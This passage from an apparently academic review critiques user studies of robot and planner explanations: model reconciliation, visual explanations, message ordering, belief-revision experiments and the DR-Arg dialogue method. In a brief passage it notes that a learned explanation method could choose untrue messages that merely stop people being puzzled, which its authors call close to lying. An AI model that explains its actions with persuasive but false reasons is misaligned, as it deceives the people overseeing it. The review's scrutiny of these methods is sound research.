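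The growth in trust is hard to attribute to the explanations. The researchers didn't measure trust before the game, so the result depends on participants' memory of how they felt at the start. Participants also saw a dozen plans from a robot that never proposed an impossible one, which might have increased their trust without any explanations. Their requests for explanations don't provide independent evidence of growing trust either. If they had come to rely on the robot's judgment, they might have requested fewer explanations as the game went on, but Chakraborti and colleagues found no clear trend.

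## How wording, pictures and selection affect understanding

In the rescue game of Chakraborti and colleagues, every explanation appeared as a set of changes to the player's map. Few planning tasks are so easy to picture, and a planner's raw output is hard to read. Other researchers have varied how the agent shows the differences between its model and the user's, which differences it chooses, how much detail it gives and in what order. Most of them say they measured understanding, but they did so in very different ways. Some participants answered questions or repaired a plan, while others labelled a robot's moves or rated their own confidence.

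### Pictures and text

Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021), in *VizXP*, compared pictures with text in a delivery task. A package had to get from one city to another by truck and airplane, and each city had two locations, one of them a hub. The researchers gave every participant a description of the task with one planted error. For half of them, it left out the rule that airplanes fly only between hubs, which calls for an explanation about an action. For the other half, it put the package in the wrong starting place, which calls for an explanation about the starting situation. The researchers group explanations about goals with those about the starting situation, but no participant received one about a goal.

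Participants first made a plan that worked in the faulty description, and could test it with a button. They then learned that the description contained errors and received an explanation. One group saw only the text of the explanation. The other saw the text along with a diagram of the places and vehicles, and a chart of the plan's actions with wrong or missing conditions in color. This second group had also used the diagrams while making the first plan, so they had some practice in reading them.

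Everyone then answered seven questions about the explanation and tried to repair their plan without the test button. A repair counted as correct if the new plan worked in the agent's model. Of 200 people recruited online, 30 failed to make a valid first plan and one failed the attention checks, which left 169.

| Measure | Text and pictures (86 people) | Text alone (83 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
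| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 | 0.02 |
| Participants who repaired their plan | 69.8% | 62.7% | 0.41 |
| Average time for a successful repair | 203 seconds | 251 seconds | 0.48 |

Only the difference in question scores is statistically significant, and it is small. The format accounts for about 4% of the variation. The paper gives a sample size of 193 for that test, more than the 169 participants, without explaining why. Pictures helped about equally with both kinds of error, raising scores by 0.6 of a question for the missing rule and 0.7 for the package's location.

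Eleven participants answered at least six questions correctly but failed to repair their plans. Kumar and colleagues blame typing errors and conclude that the questions are the better measure of understanding. These participants may instead have known the rule but not worked out what it meant for their plan. Someone can remember that airplanes fly only between hubs and still forget to send the package to the hub by truck. The repair rate may matter more to a designer whose users have to act on an explanation. Even with pictures, about 30% of participants ended up with a plan that didn't work.

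### Which kinds of difference people prefer

The search for a minimal explanation counts every statement as one item, whether it describes an effect or a condition. For the Fetch robot, "tucking the arm lowers the torso" describes an effect and "moving requires a lowered torso" describes a condition, but they count equally. If two sets of statements are the same size and both make the plan optimal, the size criterion does not favor either.

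In a two-page report, *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) examined how much importance people give to different kinds of model difference. They found that people seem to prefer explanations related to the effects of actions. This may be because knowing an action's effects helps the listener understand what the action is for.

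A designer could use this result to choose between explanations of equal length, but neither it nor the delivery study shows whether people understand effects better than conditions or starting facts. The delivery study's two planted errors concerned a condition and a starting fact, and the researchers left effects out of the diagrams because no explanation needed them.

### Learning what to say without a model of the listener

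To compute a minimal explanation, a planner needs an attributed model to start from. Sreedharan, Hernandez and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, replace that model with data on how people react to explanations. In their example, a warehouse robot has to take a fragile box to an inspection station before delivering it, and a new employee can't see why it makes the detour. The method works as follows:

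1. The designers write a list of messages that each state part of the robot's model, for example that fragile boxes need inspection at station 1.
2. People read some of the messages, watch the robot and label each of its moves as "explicable" or "inexplicable".
3. A decision tree, a simple program that classifies cases by checking one feature after another, learns to predict the label. Its inputs are the robot's position, its action and the messages the person has read.
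4. When the robot has to explain new behavior, it looks for the set of messages S with the lowest value of cost(S) + w · n(S). Here n(S) is the number of moves that the tree expects people to find inexplicable after reading S, and w is the weight the designer gives to each such move.

The method assumes that new listeners start out with much the same beliefs as the people who supplied the labels.

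The researchers recruited 45 workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. They taught the participants a few rules, for instance that the robot visits station 1 when its battery is low and otherwise takes the shortest route. The participants then watched eight runs in which the robot went to station 1 even though its battery was full. They saw the first run without a message and read one of seven messages, in random order, before each later run. The researchers excluded seven people who had found nothing inexplicable in the first run, which left 38.

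The tree predicted people's labels with a cross-validation score of 0.935, measured on data it had not learned from. But a program that always answered "explicable" would have been right about 93% of the time, because only about 7% of the labels in the researchers' test sample were "inexplicable". The researchers also report a precision of 0.964 and a recall of 0.957 without stating which label these figures refer to. The tree found nearly all the "inexplicable" moves if the figures refer to that label, but missed almost half of those moves if they refer to "explicable".

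The tree predicted that the rule about inspecting fragile boxes would be enough to justify the detour, even if nobody had told the listener that this box was fragile. People could apparently infer that from the robot's behavior. The formal minimal explanation is longer because it does not account for such inferences.

The study tested whether people with similar backgrounds react consistently enough for a program to learn from them, but not whether the program's explanations help anyone. Testing that would have required giving new participants the messages the program chose and comparing their effects with those of other messages. Participants who had read more messages had also watched more runs, so familiarity with the robot could explain some of the change in their labels.

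The method also counts any message that stops people from being puzzled as a success. The researchers point out that the messages need not be true, and they call the resemblance to lying "troubling". In their experiment the messages came from the robot's model because the designers chose this, whereas in ordinary model reconciliation the algorithm requires it.

### Level of detail and vocabulary

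Listeners may also think about a task in less detail than the planner does. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) represents such a person's model as a simplified version of the planner's that leaves out some kinds of fact. The agent looks for the smallest addition to that model that resolves the person's confusion. The first tests of this method were run only on computers, without human participants.

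A later experiment tested whether less detail is easier to work with. Twenty-eight students played a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, in which they had to turn on a switch first. They knew which actions existed but not what each one required. Whenever they tried an impossible action, half saw the complete state of the game and all its rules. The other half saw only the information related to one unmet condition, along with any conditions from their earlier mistakes.

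The group with less detail finished in 164 seconds on average, against 201 for the other group, and reported a lower workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire (8.4 against 10.1). With 14 people per group, these differences are imprecise. The program picked the unmet condition at random instead of searching for the best level of detail, so the experiment is stronger evidence for omitting detail than for the researchers' method of choosing what to omit.

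A short explanation can still fail if the listener doesn't know its terms. In *PLEASE*, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2023) remove unfamiliar terms through an operation called forgetting. For example, if an explanation contains the statements "d implies b" and "a and b together imply c", and the listener doesn't know the term b, the program can combine them into "a and d together imply c", so the listener can draw the conclusion without learning what b means.

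To test this, they told 120 people that a robot had sent data while moving across a grid, and gave them an explanation in which Greek letters replaced some of the terms. Participants knew the meaning of one, two or three letters. In each of these three groups, 20 people received an explanation that used only the vocabulary they knew, and 20 received the standard one. All participants then rated seven statements on a five-point scale.

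| Letters with a known meaning | "Helped me understand the robot's decision": adapted / standard | "I am confident in my understanding": adapted / standard | Statements with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.90 / 2.65 | 4.15 / 2.30 | 7 of 7 |
| Two | 4.45 / 2.60 | 4.30 / 2.65 | 7 of 7 |
| Three | 3.60 / 2.70 | 3.45 / 2.75 | 3 of 7 |

The benefit is large in the first two conditions, but people were unlikely to be satisfied with an explanation full of undefined symbols. All seven measures are also self-ratings. Participants felt they understood the robot's decision, but the researchers didn't ask them to give the reason for it.

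### Order and timing

The order of the messages may matter, although the warehouse method assumes it doesn't. If a supervisor who expects route A hears "C is clear", "A is blocked" and "B is blocked", in that order, she switches first to B and then to C. If she hears "B is blocked", "C is clear" and "A is blocked", she switches only once, from A to C. In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) suggest that people replan after each new fact, so an explanation should take less effort if it causes smaller changes of plan along the way.

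The researchers first collected explanations from people who had to guide someone out of a building after an earthquake. A program learned from these which order people prefer, and it matched 23 of 27 new explanations. The researchers then tested listeners, who imagined escaping from a damaged nuclear plant, heard one at a time which places were dangerous, and had to find the right route. One group heard the dangers in an order learned from other people's explanations, another in random order, and a third in order of distance from the starting point.

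| Order | Participants who found the correct plan | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from people | 26 of 27 (96%) | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 (85%) | 52.5 |
| By distance | 8 of 12 (67%) | 58.4 |

The difference in workload is statistically significant, but the evidence for better plans is weak. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.25 for the learned order against the random one. The learned order does better against the distance order (p of about 0.02), but that group had only 12 people. The researchers also discarded 76 of 163 responses from participants who failed a check question or took longer than four minutes. They don't report how many people started in each group. If a confusing order slowed people down, the time limit would have removed those it affected most.

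An agent can also spread an explanation over the course of the plan, but this helps only if each part comes at the right moment. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) had participants supervise a simulated Mars rover without knowing, for instance, that its camera needs calibrating. They marked each of 30 actions as questionable or not, and the researchers had inserted two random actions that deserved to be questioned. Participants marked about five actions on average when facts arrived shortly before the actions they explained. They marked 7.3 when they received a minimal explanation all at once, and 8.8 when the researchers divided it at random and spread the parts evenly over the plan.

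Zakershahrak and colleagues interpret the smaller number of objections as greater trust. But they kept only 94 of the 150 participants and excluded those who had failed to identify the planted actions. Their results show that well-timed explanations reduced unnecessary objections, but not whether the explanations also made people more likely to miss an action that really was wrong.

A third experiment tested explanations that group facts by their cause. In *Are We On The Same Page?* (2020), Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama had a robot guide a trapped person out of a damaged building. The robot could say that the power was out, which explained both a locked door and a dead elevator, and add details only if necessary. After each explanation, participants named the next action in the plan. The researchers used 54 of 68 responses and report an accuracy of 94% for grouped explanations, 87% for explanations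 spread over the plan and 78% for the learned order. However, they describe the 94% as the share of responses that their method matched (51 of 54), so it is unclear whether the figure measures how well participants predicted the robot's actions or whether the program predicted their answers.

### Recalling, predicting and knowing whether the agent is right

Suppose the robot tells the supervisor that A and B are blocked and C is clear. If she can repeat this later, she has recalled what the robot believes. The seven questions in the delivery study come closest to measuring recall. Repairing the plan also required participants to use what they had learned.

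A listener can remember every word of an explanation that meets the formal definition and still be unable to predict what the robot will do on the next task. For example, if she sends the robot to the storeroom, it won't go, because its map shows the storeroom as blocked. She will expect it to go because the minimal explanation left that fact out.

People can like an explanation that does not help them predict a system's decisions. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) studied a robot that manages conversations with groups. In an online experiment, participants watched video clips and compared layered explanations with flat ones. They chose the layered ones significantly more often when they saw both side by side, but neither kind helped them predict the robot's decisions better than having no explanation. People could likewise prefer effects and rate familiar vocabulary highly without predicting any better.

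Remembering the explanation or predicting the robot's behavior doesn't tell the supervisor whether route A is really blocked. The delivery study could not separate knowing what is true from recalling the explanation. The researchers had told participants that their original description was wrong, so the agent's rule about hubs was also the true rule. To separate the two, a researcher would have to ask both "Is route A blocked on the robot's map?" and "Is route A blocked?" A supervisor who has just come through route A should answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

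## What people do with beliefs that an explanation contradicts

Choosing which differences to state in this way assumes that the listener will accept exactly those differences and change nothing else. In the formal update H + E, a supervisor who hears that A and B are blocked and C is clear changes only those three facts on her map. She still believes that the storeroom is clear, and she has no new doubts about the map as a whole. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) used everyday statements to test whether people change their beliefs this little. Most participants changed more than the new information required, although the size of the effect depends on how the researchers counted changes.

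### Changing as little as possible

Suppose someone believes that worried people find it difficult to concentrate, and that Alice was worried. They then learn that Alice did not find it difficult to concentrate. If they accept this and allow no exceptions to the rule, they have to give up either the rule or the belief that Alice was worried, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

Belief revision theory, a field between logic and artificial intelligence, studies such choices. One of its main principles is minimal change, which means keeping as many of the old beliefs as possible. Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son (2020) write in *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning* that this principle underlies the AGM postulates, the field's best-known conditions for rational revision. Someone who follows it will not also drop her belief that worried people sleep badly, because the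 news about Alice's concentration has no bearing on that belief.

Model reconciliation treats the listener similarly. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) models the listener as adding the stated facts, dropping the beliefs that conflict with them and keeping everything else.

Chakraborti and colleagues wrote in 2017 that model reconciliation "aims to make minimal changes to the human's model". A minimal explanation, the shortest message that works, is different from a minimal revision, the smallest change in beliefs that accommodates the message. Even a one-line explanation can lead someone to rethink a great deal.

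Even a minimal revision can change beliefs about things the agent didn't mention. Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son distinguish between correcting a description of an unchanged world and recording that the world has changed. Suppose the supervisor knows that exactly one of two doors is locked, but not which, and the robot tells her that the first is locked. If nothing in the building has changed, the second must be unlocked. If the robot means that a guard has since made sure the first is locked, the second may be locked too. A statement such as "A is blocked" doesn't indicate whether it corrects a description or reports a change.

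### Three experiments with everyday beliefs

Vasileiou and colleagues used Prolific, a website for finding study participants, to recruit 62 people for their first experiment and 60 for each of the other two. Each experiment had nine problems, three of each type, on topics such as sugary drinks, company profits and struck matches. Each problem combined one or two if-then rules with a fact about a particular case, followed by a new fact that conflicted with them.

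| Problem type | Earlier statements | New fact |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | Worried people find it difficult to concentrate. Alice was worried. | Alice did not find it difficult to concentrate. |
| Type II | As in Type I, and worried people have insomnia. | Alice did not find it difficult to concentrate. |
| Type III | As in Type II. | Alice did not find it difficult to concentrate and did not have insomnia. |

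In Experiment 1, participants explained the conflict in their own words, and the researchers identified which belief each explanation would overturn. They classed the explanation that Alice might have good ways of coping with worry as non-minimal because it overturned the rule, and the explanation that she perhaps wasn't worried as minimal because it overturned the earlier fact. They reasoned that giving up a rule loses more information because a rule covers many cases.

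In Experiment 2, the researchers gave participants explanations taken from the more plausible answers in Experiment 1. For Alice, the explanation was that people with effective coping strategies may be able to concentrate despite being worried. Participants described which statements they would keep, discard or alter. The researchers counted an answer as non-minimal if it changed a rule or more than two statements, and as minimal if it changed only the earlier fact.

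Experiment 3 used specific rules instead of general ones. Alice's problem had eight rules, covering two people (Alice and John), two worries (a presentation and an exam) and two effects (lost concentration and insomnia). Two facts stated that both worries had occurred. Participants then learned that Alice had not lost concentration during her presentation, read the explanation about coping strategies, and chose whether to keep, discard or alter each statement.

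| | Classified answers | Non-minimal, all types | Type I | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 499 | 83% | 82% | 87% | 81% |
| Experiment 2 | 483 | 86% | 79% | 91% | 86% |
| Experiment 3 | 472 | 67% | 72% | 65% | 64% |

In the third experiment, people changed 2.14 statements on average in Type I problems and 2.87 in Type II problems, where one change would have removed the conflict. They changed 3.81 in Type III problems, where two would have been enough.

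### What the researchers counted as non-minimal

"Minimal" has a different meaning in Experiment 3 than in the first two experiments, so the lower figure there doesn't show that people became more economical in revising their beliefs. In the first two, whether a revision is minimal depends on which kind of belief a person changes, and in the third it depends on how many. Changing one rule and nothing else is non-minimal by the first definition but, in a Type I or II problem, minimal by the second.

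Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that the standard theory for sets of beliefs like these would accept giving up either the rule or the fact. Much of the 83% in Experiment 1 may therefore reflect a preference for doubting rules over facts, which is sensible when everyone can think of exceptions. The Type III problems are more informative because a person has to give up two rules to keep believing that Alice was worried, while dropping that one fact would resolve the contradiction. People still chose an explanation that counted against the rules in 81% of the classified answers.

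Experiment 1 also measured explanations, and the researchers inferred the revisions from them. A person who writes that Alice copes well with worry may still believe that worried people usually find it difficult to concentrate, and may never have believed that they always do. The question "Why did Alice not find it difficult to concentrate?" also prompts people to name a cause rather than doubt that she was worried.

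The reported p-value for this experiment, about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰, matches a calculation that treats all 499 answers as independent, although they came from 62 people. The preference is strong enough to hold up under a more careful test, but the evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests.

*Explanation-based Belief Revision* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024), an earlier account of the first two experiments, gives reason for caution about the 86%. It reports the same counts as the later paper for Experiment 1 and for the Type II and III problems of Experiment 2, so the two papers describe the same data and don't confirm each other. It also states that participants in Experiment 2 saw only Type II and III problems. The later paper still reports 60 participants but adds 165 classified answers to Type I problems, without explaining where they came from.

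The definitions of a minimal answer also differ. In the 2024 paper, a minimal answer in Experiment 2 changed a single statement of either kind. Under the 2025 definition, changing a single rule is non-minimal. Both definitions can produce the same counts only if nobody changed one rule and nothing else, which is hard to believe for the Type II problems, where changing one rule is the obvious response to the explanation. One of the papers has probably misdescribed the coding, so the 86% could mean either that people changed rules or that they changed several statements.

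Experiment 3 is the best evidence that people revise more than they need to, because the researchers counted changes to individual statements. But some of the extra changes follow naturally from the explanation. If Alice's coping strategies helped her through a presentation, they might also help her in an exam, so a careful reader could alter that rule too. Because the explanation is about people in general, the reader might also alter the two rules about John's concentration. All four changes would be reasonable. Participants changed more than the new fact required, but perhaps no more than they needed to apply the explanation consistently. No comparison group did the same task without an explanation, so we can't tell how many of the changes the explanation caused.

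### From everyday rules to a map

None of these problems was a planning task, so any lesson for planning is an inference, though it seems a plausible one. A person who learns that a corridor is blocked may look for a cause, as the participants in Experiment 1 did when asked to. She may then doubt the neighboring corridors if she supposes that a ceiling has collapsed, or her whole map if she supposes that it is out of date.

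Such doubts can move a supervisor's beliefs closer to the robot's model or further from it. In the three-route example, once she learns that her map was wrong about A, B and C, she might begin to suspect that the storeroom is blocked too, which would match the robot's map. If there were also a fourth route, D, five steps long and blocked on both maps, the robot wouldn't mention it because the maps agree about it. But if she no longer trusted her map, she might think that D could be open, in which case the eight-step route C would no longer look best.

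A monotonic explanation would not prevent the supervisor's doubt about D. Sreedharan and colleagues define such an explanation as one that stays valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. D is blocked in that model, and the supervisor's doubt comes from her own reasoning. To settle it, the robot would have to tell her that D is blocked, but the set E cannot include that statement because it contains only differences between the two models.

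The effects may be smaller in planning than in the experiments, for three reasons. First, a planner's explanation typically contains single facts, such as "A is blocked", whereas the explanations in Experiments 2 and 3 described general causes that invited people to think of other cases. Second, participants were revising statements they had just read, but a supervisor may have known her building for years. Third, participants revised their beliefs about the world, whereas the supervisor may update only what she believes about the robot's map.

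### Why these experiments cannot measure acceptance

Vasileiou and colleagues write that they designed the experiments so that participants would accept the new fact. In Experiment 1, the instructions described it as something "you know, for a fact, to be true". The coding had one category for changing rules and another for changing earlier facts, but none for rejecting the new one. This design suits their question, because a person who doesn't believe the new fact has no conflict to resolve.

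Participants in Experiment 2 were also told that the explanation came from a trustworthy source. The stated reason was to ensure that they didn't discard it. The results can therefore show how people revise their beliefs to fit an explanation they have been asked to trust, but not how many would have trusted it without being asked.

Some participants in Experiment 1 denied the new information even though the researchers had told them it was true. The researchers couldn't classify 11% of the answers (about 59, if everyone completed all nine problems), and they describe these as answers that affirmed the new information, denied it or were too vague. They don't count the denials separately, so denials made up at most 11% of the answers.

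Experiments 2 and 3 may also have included participants who didn't believe the new fact. The researchers set aside answers that left a contradiction in place, such as keeping every earlier belief. But participants who didn't believe the new fact had good reason to keep all their beliefs, and doing so left them with no contradiction. The papers don't report how many people kept all their beliefs, or why.

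Vasileiou and Yeoh ran the first two experiments to test a theory of belief revision that has the same limit. Under their revision method, the listener always ends up believing the fact being explained. They contrast it with an older method that lets the listener reject both the explanation and that fact. They acknowledge that a person's skepticism affects which beliefs she gives up, but leave this for future work.

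Other experiments suggest that the trusted-source instruction could matter a good deal. In *The effects of source trustworthiness and inference type on human belief revision*, Wolf, Rieger and Knauff (2012) varied who had stated the earlier beliefs. When a new fact conflicted with those beliefs, people trusted a rule less if it came from someone in a less trusted occupation, such as a used-car salesman, than if it came from a pilot or a firefighter. Here too, the researchers presented the new fact as true.

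People often side with their own experience when they are free to reject what someone tells them. Mercier and Van der Henst (2005), in *The Source of Beliefs in Conflicting and Non Conflicting Situations*, gave each of 96 students one of four short stories. In one, the student is a salesperson who often drives from Leeds to Birmingham and knows the fastest route. A colleague who has made the trip several times then names a different route as the fastest. Across the four stories, 65% of the students in this position kept their original belief. When the first belief came from the colleague and the student's own trips contradicted it, only 21% kept it.

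The number of trips doesn't explain this preference, because in the second version most students still trusted their own experience even though the colleague had more. However, the students only imagined their experience, and another driver, rather than a robot, contradicted them. The colleague also gave no reason for disagreeing. An explanation might have persuaded more students, or given them something specific to dispute.

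## What happens when people can question the explanation

Participants in the belief-revision experiments could only read the explanation and decide what to do with it. DR-Arg, a method for dialogues between a person and an AI system, lets the person ask for reasons and raise objections. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues introduced the method in *DR-HAI* (2023) under that name and renamed it DR-Arg in the version they published in 2024.

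In ordinary model reconciliation, the agent starts with a model it attributes to the person and delivers the whole explanation at once. In DR-Arg, the agent starts without such a model and learns from the person's replies what she disputes.

### The four moves

The agent has a finite list of logical statements, R, and the listener has another, H. Some statements are facts, such as "B is blocked", and others are rules, such as "if A is clear, C is not the best route". Vasileiou and colleagues define H as the listener's approximation of what the agent knows, and H may be empty. An argument is a set of statements that proves a claim, where every statement is needed for the proof. A counterargument is an argument whose premises contradict those of another argument.

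| Move | Who may use it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Query: ask for the reason for a claim | Listener | To open the dialogue, and later about any claim by the agent that H does not imply and that she has not yet asked about |
| Support: give an argument for the claim | Agent | Directly after a query, if R contains an argument the agent has not used |
| Refute: give a counterargument | Both | When the other side has stated something to which one has a new counterargument |
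| Understand: acknowledge what the other has said | Both | When no other move is available |

The 2023 version called the last move "agree-to-disagree". The two sides take turns. The listener refutes if she can, queries if she can't refute, and otherwise acknowledges, which ends the dialogue. The dialogue always ends, because both lists are finite and neither side may repeat an argument.

Vasileiou and colleagues illustrate the rules with a nine-move dialogue that uses letters for statements. With facts from the three-route example in place of the letters, the dialogue runs as follows.

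| | Speaker and move | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervisor, query | Why is C the best route? |
| 2 | Robot, support | C is clear and B is blocked, and in that case C is the best route. |
| 3 | Supervisor, refute | A is clear, and if A is clear, C is not the best route. |
| 4 | Robot, refute | There is rubble in A, and a corridor with rubble in it is not clear. |
| 5 | Supervisor, query | Why do you think there is rubble in A? |
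| 6 | Robot, support | The scanner detected rubble there this morning, and what it detects is there. |
| 7 | Supervisor, refute | The scanner was off this morning, and a scanner that is off detects nothing. |
| 8 | Robot, understand | |
| 9 | Supervisor, understand | |

The supervisor wins this exchange because the robot cannot answer her last objection. The method then updates her list, H, with the robot's arguments. Starting with the most recent argument, it adds the premises to H and removes only as many of her earlier statements as needed to avoid a contradiction. It continues until H implies everything she asked about, in this case that C is the best route and that there is rubble in A.

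1. The method adds that the scanner detected rubble and that what it detects is there. It removes the rule that a scanner that is off detects nothing.
2. It adds that there is rubble in A and that a corridor with rubble in it is not clear. It removes "A is clear".
3. It adds that C is clear, that B is blocked, and that C is therefore the best route.

These steps follow the paper's calculation, which keeps the first half of the supervisor's objection and drops the second. Her list now contains the statements that the scanner was off and that it detected rubble.

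### Why every dialogue counts as a success

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every finished dialogue is successful. A dialogue succeeds, by their definition, if the listener's updated list implies the claims she asked about. Write P for the premises that the method adds and G for the old statements that it removes. The updated list is

H′ = (H ∪ P) \ G,

where G may contain only statements from H that are not in P. The agent's premises are therefore safe from removal. They also prove the agent's claim by themselves, because that is what makes them an argument for it. So H′ must imply the claim.

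The proof doesn't depend on anything else, including whether the premises are true, what the listener believed before or how good her objections were. The supervisor's remark about the scanner does not affect the outcome, because no move changes R. A robot whose map is wrong in every detail would succeed just as reliably, as long as its statements didn't contradict one another. The theorem guarantees that the agent can give grounds for each of its claims, but it can't be used to judge whether a dialogue has gone well, because every finished dialogue succeeds.

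The researchers reply that they want the listener to understand the agent, even though the user "may end up disagreeing with the decisions despite understanding why". They chose the final move for that reason, instead of one that would signal acceptance. In the example from their user study, a household robot explains why it thinks it has no internet connection, and the user is meant to understand its reasons whether or not it is offline.

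This is a good answer as long as H represents the supervisor's idea of what the robot believes. The robot is the best authority on its own beliefs, so she should accept its premises as a description of them. The answer may also be more useful to her than a minimal explanation, which would have told her only that A and B are blocked and C is clear. She now knows that the robot's belief about A rests on one scanner reading, so she knows where to look for the mistake.

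But the refute move fits poorly with that reading of H. The supervisor draws her objections from H, and "the scanner was off this morning" is something she believes about the world, not something she thinks the robot believes. If H contains her own beliefs, the update makes her accept a conclusion she had good reason to reject. The same list has to represent both her own beliefs and what she thinks the robot believes, much as the commander's map did in the search-and-rescue example. The researchers also describe dialectic as a way "to determine truth via logical argumentation", which seems to require that either side can turn out to be wrong. In DR-Arg only the listener's list can change, although other systems let her objections change the agent's model.

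Their measure of understanding has the same direction. It is the overlap between the two lists,

Σ = α · 2|H ∩ R| / (|H| + |R|) + (1 − α) · 2|E(H) ∩ E(R)| / (|E(H)| + |E(R)|),

where E(H) and E(R) are the conclusions that follow from each list and α sets the weight of shared statements against shared conclusions. With equal weights, the overlap in the nine-move example reaches 0.86 after the dialogue, against 0.48 after a single explanation. In the computer tests of the 2023 version, the dialogue raised the overlap by more than a single explanation did in 46 of 48 settings. This is hardly surprising, since a dialogue usually passes on more of the agent's statements. The simulated dialogues lasted between 5 and 155 moves, and few people would sit through the longest ones.

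### The robot that lost its connection

Vasileiou and colleagues tested the method with 100 participants recruited on Prolific, of whom 97 finished. All had at least an undergraduate education. They imagined that they had bought a cleaning robot called Roomie a month ago, had paid for the full package and were only now setting it up. A red icon in the app showed "DISCONNECTED". They also read in the introduction that the app's status line showed "connected", that the internet cable was secure at both ends, and that a flashing light beside the port suggested the port was in use.

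Everyone began with the question "Why are you disconnected?" One group of 49 received a single explanation, which a program computed on the assumption that participants believed what the introduction had told them. The other 48 had a dialogue in which they could respond to Roomie's answers with four questions the researchers had prepared as counterarguments, and could stop when they liked. Both groups then answered four multiple-choice test questions, with a bonus of up to $2 for correct answers, and rated their satisfaction.

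| | Single explanation | Dialogue, everyone | Dialogue, more than one question | Dialogue, one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 49 | 48 | 37 | 11 |
| Comprehension, out of 4 | 0.30 | 2.60 | 2.94 | about 1.5 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | about 3.0 |

The researchers report the first three columns, and the last is calculated from them. They conclude that dialogue promotes understanding more effectively than a single explanation.

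The difference in comprehension is very large, but the low score is more surprising than the high one. Each test question had four possible answers, so blind guessing would have averaged 1.00. The first group scored 0.30, or about 15 correct answers out of 196, when guessing would have produced about 49. That is far too few to be bad luck, so something must have led these participants to the wrong answers, most likely the introduction.

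| Test question | Correct answer | Wrong answers that match the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Roomie have no internet connection? | Hardware lock | None |
| Why were there issues despite the full package? | License expired | None |
| Why was a light flashing next to the port? | Battery low | The port was in use |
| Why did the app show Roomie as connected? | App outdated | Roomie was connected; all cables were secure |

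A participant who had heard nothing about the battery would sensibly choose "the port was in use", because the introduction had suggested it. The correct answers are facts about Roomie that nobody could work out from the introduction, so the score suggests that the single explanation left out most of what the test covered.

The method does not require the explanation to include these facts. In the nine-move example, the single explanation consists of the robot's argument in move 2 and an instruction to drop the belief that A is clear. It leaves out the rubble and the scanner because the conclusion follows without them. Likewise, Roomie could explain why it is offline without mentioning why the app shows it as online. Vasileiou and colleagues suggest that the first group may have done badly because its members couldn't ask follow-up questions and received only information chosen for an assumed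 listener.

So the study probably compares people who were told the answers with people who weren't. The comparison is still a fair criticism of single explanations, since a user who wants to get Roomie working needs to know about the expired license, and an explanation that answers only the first question may not mention it. But the study can't show that asking questions helps people understand what they hear. To test that, the researchers would have needed a third group that read one continuous text containing everything the dialogue group heard.

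The subgroups fit this interpretation. Someone who learned one of the four facts and guessed the rest would score 1.75 on average, or closer to 1 if the introduction misled them on the rest. The 11 people who asked only one question scored about 1.5. The 37 who asked more scored about twice as much, and Vasileiou and colleagues take this as a sign that engaging in the dialogue improved understanding. It may have, but these people chose to continue. They may have been more curious, more careful or keener on the bonus than those who stopped, and any of these traits could also have raised their scores. Removing the quick finishers from only one group also undoes the benefit of having separate groups, since the first group surely included impatient people too.

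The satisfaction ratings are a little easier to interpret because they don't depend on the tested facts in the same way. The dialogue group was more satisfied by about 0.6 of a point. However, the 11 people who asked one question were about as satisfied as those who got a single explanation, so just having the option to ask doesn't seem to have pleased them much. One of the rated statements was that the participant would have liked to ask more questions, and people who couldn't ask any had an obvious reason to agree.

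Participants in the dialogue group were also limited to a prepared set of objections, and Roomie had a correct answer to each. They could not type their own, such as "I renewed the license yesterday", which would have been false in the story.

### Doubting what a robot reports about itself

DR-Arg's update assumes that a listener believes the agent's stated reasons, at least as a report of its own beliefs. An experiment on a different kind of explanation gives some reason to doubt this. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2018) asked people in an online study to carry a table out of a room with a robot. The robot's sensors could detect the exit properly only if the robot faced the door. When a person started turning the table the other way, the robot tried to change their mind.

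The robot did so in one of three ways. In the first condition, it moved and gave commands such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", and every participant switched to its strategy. In the second, it only moved, and 60% switched. In the third, it moved and said "I think I know the best way of doing the task". This did not have a similar positive effect, and participants questioned in their written comments whether the robot was being truthful.

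In a follow-up study, the researchers tried a more specific statement: "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera." People were significantly more likely to adapt to the robot after hearing it. This statement resembles a model difference because it gives a condition that the robot's action must meet, whereas the earlier one only asserted that the robot knew best. The earlier result is therefore weak evidence about how people would respond to a statement such as "A is blocked".

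The study by Nikolaidis and colleagues shows that some listeners decide whether to believe a robot before they consider what follows from its words. None of DR-Arg's four moves lets a listener express that doubt. She can refute a statement if she has a counterargument, but she can't simply decline to believe it. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that their participants had no way to check the robot's reason. The robot's sentence about its camera may have persuaded people because it sounded like a reason, and it would have sounded the same if the camera had been at the back. The success of the commands isn't evidence of understanding either, because a command gives no reason.

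### Asking in one's own words

People may also struggle to think of questions to ask a planner. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) reports that lay users had this trouble in a pilot study and asked only a narrow range of questions. The main study compared a fixed menu of questions with a chat interface based on a language model, GPT-4.1-mini. The explanations covered conflicts between goals, not differences between models. For instance, a parent cannot both cook dinner and take the children to a match if both happen in the evening.

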